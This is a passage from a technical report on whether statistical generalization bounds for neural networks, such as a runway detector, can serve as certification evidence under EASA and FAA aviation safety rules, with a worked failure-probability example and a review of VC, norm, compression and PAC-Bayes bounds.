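# Statistical generalization bounds as certification evidence for airborne neural networks

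## What certification asks of an airborne function and what a statistical bound says

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on how often a machine-learning model will be wrong on new data. It holds with a stated confidence and under assumptions about where the data come from. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has worked with companies such as the Swiss developer Daedalean on using these bounds as evidence that a neural network is safe to use on board. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The proposal is to prove a limit on the network's error and use it in the aircraft's safety assessment, the analysis in which a manufacturer shows that dangerous failures will be rare enough.

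A convenient example is a runway detector, a network that takes an image from a forward-facing camera and returns the positions of the runway's corners in that image. EASA and Daedalean chose a visual landing aid as the use case for their first joint project, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the report on their second.

### Failure conditions and their permitted rates

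Aviation regulators classify what can go wrong by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. They call such an effect a failure condition, and one device can contribute to several. If the runway detector returns nothing, the pilots rely on their eyes and other instruments, and the effect may be minor. If it places the runway a hundred metres to the left while an autopilot follows its output, people may die. The computer scientist John Rushby notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that it is often more serious for a function to do the wrong thing than to stop.

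The current American scale for large airplanes stands in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration whose classes and probabilities match EASA's. A failure condition with no safety effect carries no probability requirement. For the other four classes the limits per flight hour are as follows, next to the milder ones that the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) gives for light airplanes with a single piston engine:

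| Failure condition | Typical effect | Large airplanes | Light airplanes, one piston engine | Software level, large airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | B |
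| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | A |

These figures are orders of magnitude. For large airplanes, the FAA lets an applicant (the company seeking approval) exceed the figure by a factor of two at the major level and three at the two levels above it. The minor figure is only for reference, so the applicant need not calculate anything at that level. Each figure is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type by their total flight hours. Where a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA applies the limit to each flight as though it lasted one hour, so an applicant cannot average a few risky minutes over a long cruise. A runway detector used for three minutes at the end of a ten-hour flight gets the same allowance as it would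 on a one-hour flight.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per airplane and divided the total equally, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. For light single-engine airplanes, the FAA assumed about one fatal accident per ten thousand hours in poor visibility, a tenth of them due to systems, and ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gave 10⁻⁶. Airplanes of up to 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) that have a turbine or more than one engine typically face a limit of 10⁻⁷, heavier small airplanes 10⁻⁸, and commuter airplanes the full 10⁻⁹. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means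 of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* lists industry standards that applicants for small airplanes can now also use. Because the limits differ by a factor of up to a thousand, the developer of a fallible network has good reason to begin with small aircraft.

Meeting the 10⁻⁹ target may be necessary, but it is not sufficient. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, and it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A runway detector that was the only safeguard against a crash would break this rule, however low its error. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

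### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can estimate from service records how often a pump wears out, but software does not wear out. Its mistakes are present from the first day and take effect when a particular combination of inputs arrives. In simple equipment, engineers could hope to find all such mistakes by exhaustive testing. For complex functions, the FAA accepts that this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It therefore lets applicants use development assurance, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA expects more rigour when the possible effect of a failure is worse, on a scale of assurance levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect).

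For software, DO-178C, an industry standard from December 2011, sets out these activities. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) outlines how developers write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and keep records that trace each step to the one before. Reviewers examine the products of every step. Testers derive cases from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Code that these tests don't reach points to a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Rushby counts 66 objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B. All of them apply at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D.

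None of this work produces a failure rate. In *AFE 87*, the report of a project with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) describe the treatment of software in safety assessments as purely qualitative. They find that it tacitly assumes the right assurance level gives enough confidence to rule out a design error as a cause of the hazard. Rushby sees a conundrum here, because the failure conditions come with tolerable rates while the evidence all concerns correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate. Rushby finds one answer attractive, which is that extra evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it serves. One could estimate a failure rate from that probability, but safety assessments do not include this calculation. The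 approach has a good record. Rushby, writing before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, reported that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error.

### Why a trained network does not fit

An airborne neural network runs as ordinary code that multiplies and adds, which DO-178C can handle. The weights are harder to certify because nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, writing from three aerospace companies, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights either, so an auditor has little to trace. Structural coverage also becomes uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test image can therefore yield 100% coverage.

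The difficulty begins with the requirements. A developer can require the detector to place each corner within ten pixels of its true position, but cannot specify how a runway looks in every light, season and state of repair. The training images have to serve as that specification. Redman and colleagues judged a training set an inadequate substitute because it may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent future inputs. Human review helps less than usual because image changes too slight for a person to notice can make a network fail.

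Formal proof is another possible route. Redman and colleagues describe Reluplex, an algorithm that has verified safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. In 2020 they considered the method computationally infeasible for networks that process images, though faster tools were already appearing. Even a faster tool would need a precisely stated property to prove, and no such statement exists for "this is a runway".

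A developer can count a runway detector's mistakes and use the error rate as substitute evidence. In the development process that Cima and colleagues describe, engineers evaluate the finished model on separate data, derive performance guarantees and pass these to the safety assessment. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* places this work under learning assurance, the agency's term for the planned activities that give confidence in a function learned from data. In the United States, the FAA is moving in a similar direction. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for a model's "expected error" and "level of confidence" and to show that the deployed system meets them.

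Unlike conventional software, a neural network would come with a failure rate, but with much weaker evidence of correctness. Engineers can use this rate in the safety assessment's calculations alongside the rates for pumps and sensors, but the randomness has a different source. Once engineers freeze the weights, the network always gives the same output for the same image. The randomness comes from which images the network receives, so the failure rate depends on both the network and its surroundings.

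### In-sample error, out-of-sample error and the gap

The runway detector is trained by supervised learning. The correct function f maps images to corner positions, but nobody can program it directly. The developer has pairs (x, f(x)) of images and corner positions marked by people, perhaps with small inaccuracies, and the training algorithm uses them to search for a model f̂ that approximates f.

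Developers divide the pairs into separate training, validation and test sets. The algorithm adjusts the weights using the training set, and the developers use the validation set to compare candidate networks and pick one. They use the test set only at the end, to evaluate the network they picked. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set calls for careful control. A team that repeatedly compares networks on the test set and keeps the best one is using its test data for development.

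Measuring error requires a scoring rule. Suppose an image scores 1 if the detector misplaces any corner by more than ten pixels, and 0 otherwise. The in-sample error, E_in, is the average score on the data the developer used to build the model. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the expected score on a new image from the operating distribution, which is the mix of situations that occurs in service. Under this rule, E_out is the probability of failure on a new image. If the developer scored the average distance in pixels instead, E_out would be a distance, and it could be small even if the detector made a few very large errors.

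The generalization gap is E_out − E_in. It tends to be positive, because training fits the weights to the accidents of the particular images as well as to what runways have in common. The developer can compute E_in but not E_out, which would take every image that service will ever bring. A generalization bound limits the unknown quantity by way of the known one:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the gap is below ε. The tolerance ε is the gap that the developer allows. The confidence parameter δ is the maximum probability of drawing data for which the bound is false.

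Most misreadings of the bound come from overlooking the phrase "over the draw of the data". Suppose a detector has an in-sample error of 0.4%, with ε = 0.6% and δ = 1%. The developer may then claim, with 99% confidence, that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of new images. If a thousand teams each collected their own images from the same distribution and trained a detector by the same method, on average at most ten would have a gap of 0.6% or more. No team could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. The 99% therefore describes the reliability of the method, while the error of any one detector is a fixed but unknown number. δ is the chance that the limit is wrong, not a failure rate, and when the limit is wrong, the bound doesn't restrict how often the detector may fail. A regulator can ask for smaller values of ε and δ, but both require more data, and at the failure rates of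 avionics the amount needed becomes very large.

The standard bound also assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each image comes from the same distribution and gives no information about the others. Video frames are far from independent. Ten three-minute approaches filmed at 30 frames a second give 54,000 images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so for many purposes the sample size is ten.

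### What the statement leaves open

An average over images gives no assurance about any particular image. The detector may fail every time on one airport's faded markings and still meet its limit if few of the images come from that airport.

E_out is an average, so it does not show how errors are spread across flights. An error rate of 1% could mean one bad frame in every hundred, which a system that follows the runway from frame to frame might smooth over. It could also mean that one approach in a hundred goes wrong from beginning to end, for example because the sun is low behind the runway. E_out is the same in both cases, but the danger is very different. The units also differ, because the bound limits errors per image and the safety assessment uses failure conditions per flight hour.

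Finally, the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the data. Developers declare an operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of conditions in which the network is meant to work, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a maximum distance from the runway. The ODD doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. Suppose the detector fails on 0.1% of images in ordinary daylight and on 5% of images with a low sun, both inside the ODD. If an operator has a low sun in 2% of its images, the out-of-sample error is about 0.2%. If another flies northern routes in winter and has a low sun in 40% of its images, the error is about 2%. The second operator's error is ten times as large with the same network and ODD, so a 1% limit that the developer proved with the first operator's data is false for the second.

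## How EASA's guidance turns a bound into a failure probability

A bound on errors per image is of little use in a safety assessment until engineers convert it into the probability of a failure condition. EASA has developed a procedure for this conversion in a series of documents that began with a 2020 research report and now includes draft rules.

### From a research report to official guidance

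The research report was *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), from EASA's first project with Daedalean. Aviation Week, in *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, reported that the study produced the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft. The report's central idea was learning assurance, with a development process to match. In a conventional project, engineers follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and then up through tests at each level. The first project extended the V into a W, according to EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), the original edition of the report on their second project. The W adds steps for preparing the data, training the model and verifying what it has learned, before engineers turn the model into aircraft software and test it again.

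In December 2021 EASA published Issue 01 of its concept paper, which covers Level 1 applications, where the system assists a person. A runway detector that outlines the runway on the pilot's display would be Level 1. Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and added Level 2, where a person and the system work as a team and the system may take actions that the person can override.

Neither issue is law, and EASA wrote in Issue 01 that the objectives were usable but not definitive. The objectives take effect through individual projects, where EASA can refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document that deals with a special question in an applicant's project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already worked this way with several manufacturers and suppliers, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

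### Providing the bound and checking it

Issue 02 sets numbered objectives and gives most of them anticipated means of compliance, which are methods EASA expects to accept. Under objective LM-04, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalization gap here as the absolute difference between out-of-sample and in-sample error, and the applicant states a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ for it.

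The applicant can calculate a complexity bound from the amount of training data and the richness of the model family. EASA gives one example, the classical Vapnik-Chervonenkis formula. The applicant can instead derive a test-set bound, which doesn't depend on the network's complexity but requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret LM-04 more loosely. They describe a mix of extensive testing on difficult data and theoretical analysis that together should show the model will not fail on new inputs. No generalization bound can show that, because a limit of 1%, for example, still allows failure on one new image in a hundred. The applicant has to include that 1% in the safety assessment.

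Two further objectives use the test data. Under one of them, LM-09, the applicant measures the finished model's performance on the test set, passes the result to the safety assessment, and explains any difference between the metrics used here and those used for the bound. This explanation is needed because developers often train a network on one measure of error and evaluate it on another, and a bound on one may not limit the other.

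Under LM-14, the applicant uses the test set to verify the bound itself. Suppose, as before, that the bound allows an out-of-sample error of up to 1%. If the detector fails on 250 of 10,000 independent test images, or 2.5%, the result contradicts the bound. The training data may have been an unlucky draw, or the training and test sets may come from different distributions. If the detector fails on 60 images, or 0.6%, the result agrees with the bound, but it does not show whether either set matches the operating distribution. Separate data objectives, DM-07 and DM-08, address that question.

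This check works best with a complexity bound, because the applicant can calculate one before looking at the test data. A test-set bound is calculated from the test results, so a meaningful check would need a second test set. EASA also warns that if developers change the data or the training after seeing the test results, as they might after a failed check, they may need a new, independent test set.

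After training, engineers convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware, often with simplified arithmetic. The converted network may give slightly different answers, so a bound for the original does not automatically cover it. Objectives IMP-06 and IMP-08 therefore require the applicant to verify that the conversion has preserved the model's properties and to measure its performance on the test set again.

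Partly because of its generalization objectives, EASA will at first accept unsupervised learning only at assurance level D. The training data in unsupervised learning do not include correct answers, which makes a generalization bound harder to provide and to check.

### From the bound to the safety assessment

Objective SA-01 covers the safety assessment, for which EASA keeps the usual procedure and adds steps for the network. The applicant lists the ways the network can fail, called failure modes, and chooses performance metrics from which engineers can estimate the probability of each one. A single overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because failing to detect a runway and reporting it in the wrong place have different effects.

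Means of compliance 7 under SA-01 connects the measured performance to the assessment. Where the assessment requires numbers, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability. Means of compliance 8 adds the generalization gap as a safety margin on the performance requirement. The applicant defines the in-sample error with a metric that reflects the hazard, adds the gap to estimate the out-of-sample error, and may use the result as the probability of the failure mode.

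EASA defends this procedure by arguing that safety engineers already work with component failure rates that are often imprecise. Under existing guidance, applicants should allow for that imprecision in a way that does not compromise safety, and EASA wants the same caution here. The comparison is fair but limited, because a neural network's failure rate could rise tenfold when an operator flies north in winter, while a pump's usually would not.

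EASA will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains no items at assurance levels A or B, citing limited experience with its guidance and the lack of means of compliance for some of the harder objectives. On large airplanes, level C, the highest level still allowed, corresponds to major failure conditions, so the strictest rate a network would have to support on its own is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

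### A worked example

EASA illustrates the chain with a nine-step approach. The following case is invented. A light single-engine airplane makes one-hour flights, each with one three-minute approach to the runway. A detector outlines the runway on a display to help the pilot line up. An outline that stays in the wrong place is a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which equals 10⁻⁴ per approach because each one-hour flight has one approach.

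In step 1 the applicant describes the network's inputs and outputs and the conventional software around it. A camera supplies an image every two seconds, or 90 per approach. The network returns the runway's corners, and the conventional software moves the runway outline only when three readings in a row agree. In step 2 the applicant lists the failure modes. If the outline is missing, the pilot looks out of the window instead, so only a misplaced outline matters here.

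In step 3, the applicant chooses as the metric the share of images in which any corner is more than ten pixels off, with a provisional threshold of 1%. Step 4 converts this metric into a failure probability, which is easy because the metric directly measures how often the failure occurs. An in-sample error of 0.4% suggests a 0.4% chance of failure on each image.

At step 5, the applicant uses the bound, with ε at 0.6% and δ at 1%, to add a margin of 0.6 percentage points to the error. If the margin were too large, say five points, EASA would have the applicant either constrain the training further to get a tighter bound or change the system around the network. Step 6 converts the error plus its margin into a failure probability of 1% per image. Over 90 images, that allows almost one misplaced runway per approach on average, so the network alone is far from meeting the limit.

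Step 7 accounts for the conventional software. Assuming the worst case, in which wrong readings always agree with each other, the outline misleads the pilot only after three wrong readings in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that three given readings are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. An approach contains 88 runs of three, so the chance is at most 88 in a million, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is just inside the limit. Most of this comes from the margin. Without it, the result would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶, because the margin raises the error rate by a factor of 2.5, which becomes about 16 when cubed.

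In step 8 the applicant looks at where the errors are high. Suppose the sun is low in 4% of approaches, and the network fails on 5% of images in those approaches and on 0.2% in the rest. The average failure rate is still 0.4%. But when the sun is low, three wrong readings in a row are 125 times as likely as step 7 assumed. These approaches raise the average chance to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is four times the limit, even with no margin added.

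Assuming independence can be even more misleading. If the 1% comes from one approach in a hundred on which every reading is wrong, waiting for three readings does not reduce the risk.

| Assumption about the errors | Chance of a misleading outline per approach (limit 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| 0.4% on every image, independent | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% on every image, independent | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.4% on average but 5% with a low sun, independent | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
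| 1% on average, all in approaches that fail throughout | 10⁻² |

The applicant might blank the display whenever the sun is low ahead, which the aircraft can work out from its clock, position and heading. The in-sample error in the remaining conditions is about 0.2%. If a new bound for those conditions has the same tolerance, the chance falls below 5 × 10⁻⁵, again assuming independent errors. In step 9 the applicant writes the results as safety requirements. The network may misplace the runway in at most 0.8% of images within the narrower ODD, the outline moves only after three agreeing readings, and the display goes blank when the sun is low ahead. Errors two seconds apart must also be independent, which will be hard to show when the two images look almost the same.

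### EASA's reservations

Under LM-04, EASA acknowledges, citing the 2020 report, that complexity bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It does not rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. For now, the developer of a runway detector would probably have to rely on a test-set bound. EASA also commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable methods. Generalization guarantees were one of its three topics, and in Issue 02 EASA leaves the refinement of LM-04, LM-14 and means of compliance 8 partly to the project's results.

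In step 5, EASA describes the bounds as holding "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". Both qualifications create problems. Under means of compliance 8, EASA says that applicants should take the averaging into account but does not prescribe how. The main safeguard is step 8, in which engineers look for regions of the ODD where errors cluster. They can find such a region only if the data contain enough images from it.

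The words "almost all" refer to δ, and EASA's nine steps contain no instruction for it. In the example, δ is 1%. A cautious engineer might assume that the outline misleads the pilot whenever the bound is false. The chance of failure, averaged over the data sets that the applicant might have drawn, is then at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ plus 1%, about a hundred times the limit. With δ at 10⁻⁵, the sum would be 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is acceptable. Using this stricter value loosens the bound fairly little, because δ enters the usual formulas only through a logarithm. But an applicant who follows the steps with the customary 1% or 5% would get a probability that looks much more certain than it is.

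In a footnote to the failure modes, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging, given the state of the art, and needs further investigation. This is its most general reservation, and a considerable one, because the chain consists of exactly that step. The example shows that the procedure can still expose a bad design, such as a detector whose errors no plausible filter could bring within the limit. It is less reliable as proof that a design is good enough, because a favourable result depends on assumptions that the bound doesn't establish.

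EASA's guidance also covers checks after approval. Under objectives SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant decides which data to record in service and sets metrics and thresholds for checking that the design assumptions still hold. EASA anticipates that one way to do this is to repeat the original safety analysis with the service data. If low-sun approaches made up 10% of flights instead of 4%, the applicant could discover this from the recorded data, but only after the airplanes had flown those approaches.

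### The draft rules and Proposed Issue 03

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. The work is based on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and presents it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. The notice covered Levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

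EASA still expects authorities to examine generalization. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they verified that a model performs adequately and has the necessary "generalisation and robustness properties". The paper gives no required value for ε or δ. At that time, EASA still described both the specifications and the next version of its guidance as proposals.

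EASA (2026) published that next version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The change to LM-04 matters most for generalization bounds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA has divided this objective in two. S-LM-06 covers generalization a priori, before testing, and SU-LM-14 covers it a posteriori, after testing. The old LM-14 also maps to SU-LM-14. The division would remove the circularity in Issue 02, where an applicant could derive a bound from the test set and then verify it on the same data.

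Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security consider complexity bounds still too loose to satisfy the a priori objective, S-LM-06, for large networks. If test-set bounds count only towards SU-LM-14, the developer of an image-processing network may have no practical way to meet S-LM-06. That will depend largely on what other evidence EASA accepts in the final text.

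Christensen and colleagues meet the a posteriori objective without statistics. They work on collision avoidance, where a large table already lists the right advice for every combination of a finite set of positions, speeds and other values. They train small networks to reproduce simplified versions of this table, run them on every entry, and store the entries the networks get wrong in a second table, which the system checks first. The combination, which they call a safety net, gives the right answer for every entry. The networks alone were right on 99.65% of entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones.

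The gap is therefore zero, with no ε or δ, but only for the listed values. The system rounds any input between them to the nearest entry. The method requires knowing the right answer for every input in advance, and nobody can list every possible image of a runway.

### The industry standard and the FAA

Applicants may eventually be able to follow an industry standard instead of EASA's concept papers. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has existed since 2019 and is writing one, called ED-324/ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to an FAA meeting, the first edition covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only up to assurance level C. It leaves other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, to a second edition.

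The work has taken longer than planned. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more between August and mid-September, and the committee aimed for a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June. In its annual report of June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried most that the standard might come too late to support its rulemaking.

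The committee's presentation also suggests that the meaning of a network's error is still disputed. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it attributes random failure only to the hardware. This traditional view leaves no obvious place for a network that is qualified but wrong on 0.8% of images. But the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error, which is much closer to EASA's calculation. The final standard will need to specify which of these figures, if any, goes into the safety assessment as a probability.

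The FAA does not appear to require a generalization bound as such. It wants applicants to specify an expected error and a level of confidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list four other characteristics: the model's precision on the development data, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. A test-set bound would supply both the expected error and the confidence level. The list does not include a limit calculated from the network's complexity before testing. The FAA has also criticized the draft standard for concentrating on the development process and paying too little attention to the finished product, which favours evidence from tests of the deployed model.

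The FAA settles such questions case by case, through documents called issue papers. An early example concerns a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a computationally heavy algorithm. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The permitted failure rate for an advisory function at level D is high enough that neither Collins nor the FAA had to rely on the long chain of calculations that EASA describes for more serious cases.

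## Bounds computed from the complexity of the network

A complexity bound must account for how many different functions the network could have learned, because a low training error alone doesn't show that the network will work on new data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 471,000 weights to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It was wrong on 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of new ones. They then trained a network of the same design on random labels, which left nothing to learn. This network memorized its training images and was wrong on only 0.7% of them, but it was wrong on 50.8% of new images, no better than guessing.

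### From one function to every function

The mathematics is simple for a detector that somebody picked before seeing any data. Suppose the developer runs it on n independent images, again scoring each one 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the images make the detector look better than it is by ε or more:

P(E_out − E_in ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 images and ε = 2%, that chance is at most about 1 in 3,000.

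The argument doesn't hold for a trained detector, because training selects the detector based on its performance on the same images. If a thousand detectors each fail on 10% of new images, any one of them has about a 0.5% chance of making no mistakes on 50 images, so about five of the thousand probably will make none. A developer who keeps the best detector will then see an in-sample error of zero.

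The repair is to make the inequality hold for every function that training could have produced. If there are M of them, the chance that the data flatter at least one is no more than the sum of the individual chances, M × exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ gives a limit on the gap that holds for all M functions at once:

ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Such a guarantee, called uniform convergence, covers any function the algorithm picks, regardless of how it picks. Because the limit on the gap depends on M only through its logarithm, choosing among a thousand detectors raises the limit only slightly. But a network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million images, the limit is then about 3.3, which rules out nothing because the gap cannot exceed 1.

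### VC dimension

Many settings produce the same outputs, so counting settings overcounts. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a better count, the number of different output patterns. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines it for functions with yes-or-no outputs. The growth function of a family of functions is the largest number of different output patterns the family can produce on m inputs. If the family can produce all 2^m patterns on some set of m inputs, it shatters that set. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

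The rule "there is a runway if the image is brighter than t" gives a family of infinitely many rules, one for each t, but the family's VC dimension is only 1. A single image can receive either answer, depending on t, but no rule in the family reports a runway in the darker of two images and not in the brighter. On m images, the family can produce at most m + 1 patterns of answers. In general, a family with VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d patterns once m exceeds d, which grows much more slowly than 2^m. The logarithm of this number grows more slowly than m, so the generalization gap approaches zero as the amount of data increases.

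Bartlett and colleagues calculated how the VC dimension grows for networks of rectified linear units, the most common kind, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between a constant times WL log(W/L) and another constant times WL log W. It therefore grows with depth even when the number of weights stays the same. For networks that return numbers, such as corner positions, theorists use a related measure, the pseudodimension, which equals the VC dimension when the network's design is fixed.

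Dziugaite and Roy used a formula of this kind to calculate an upper limit of 26 million on the VC dimension of their digit network, which they trained on only 55,000 images. They also note that the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network by current standards, has 11.7 million weights.

### The formula in EASA's guidance

As an example of a complexity bound under objective LM-04, EASA prints this formula, where n is the number of training examples:

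gap < √[(d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

A common textbook version, which goes back to Vapnik, is slightly longer:

gap < √[(d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

EASA's version leaves out the 1 and the 4. Omitting the 4 hardly changes the result, but omitting the 1 matters when data are scarce. The following values assume a VC dimension of one million, a δ of 5% and natural logarithms.

| Training images | Gap, EASA's formula | Gap, textbook formula |
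|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.002 | 1.41 |
| 1 million | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 10 million | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

In the first row, half a million images appear to give a far better guarantee than ten million, which is absurd. This happens because log(2n/d) is zero when n is half of d. Above that point, EASA's formula never gives more than about 0.86 at this VC dimension, so it can't be used to detect a vacuous bound. The textbook formula stays above 1 until the developer has about 2.7 million images. Other textbooks use a different proof and multiply everything under the root by 8, which raises the number of images needed for a gap of 0.01 about tenfold. EASA offers its formula only as an illustration, but an applicant who put real numbers into it could get a badly wrong answer.

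The two versions agree given enough data, but the amount required is impractical. At 30 frames a second, 2.7 × 10¹⁷ images would take about 285 million years to film, even if every frame were independent. The number is so large mainly because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a gap ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as much data. For networks that make no training errors, a sharper bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it still requires about 5 × 10¹² images for an error of 10⁻⁵.

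### Margins, norms and compression

A VC bound is loose because it gives the same limit to every function in the family, including those that only memorize the training data. Later bounds use properties of the particular network that training found.

Norm-based bounds combine the size of a network's weights with its margin, the amount by which the score for its answer exceeds the score for the next best. The reasoning is that a network with small weights cannot change its answers abruptly. The idea is sensible, but the resulting bounds are very loose. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a recent norm-based bound for two ordinary image classifiers. The bound on the error was about 314 million percent on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and about 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes. They attribute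 these values to the usual training objective, which keeps enlarging the weights.

Compression gives tighter bounds. If a developer can describe the network in b bits, it is one of at most 2^b networks, and the union bound needs to cover only those. EASA suggests this improvement and cites Arora and colleagues (2018), who showed that a network that tolerates noise must have a simpler counterpart that performs nearly as well. But Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, class the resulting bound as vacuous on two standard tests, MNIST and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories), meaning that it did not rule out any error rate on either.

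Zhou and colleagues compressed a digit classifier with 431,000 weights by keeping only 1.5% of the weights and storing those in four-bit codes. After an allowance for the network's tolerance of noise, its effective size was 6.23 KiB, and the bound on its error was 46%. The bound applies to the compressed network with a little random noise in its weights, so it doesn't cover the original. This matters less in aviation than elsewhere because engineers often simplify a network for the aircraft's hardware anyway, but they would have to compress it before calculating the bound.

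### PAC-Bayes bounds

Zhou and colleagues' result is part of PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which gives bounds for a probability distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior distribution Q₀ over the possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior Q, which typically puts a narrow bell curve around each trained weight.

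The usual starting point is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, which García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state as follows, here in the notation of in-sample and out-of-sample error:

kl(E_in(Q) ‖ E_out(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

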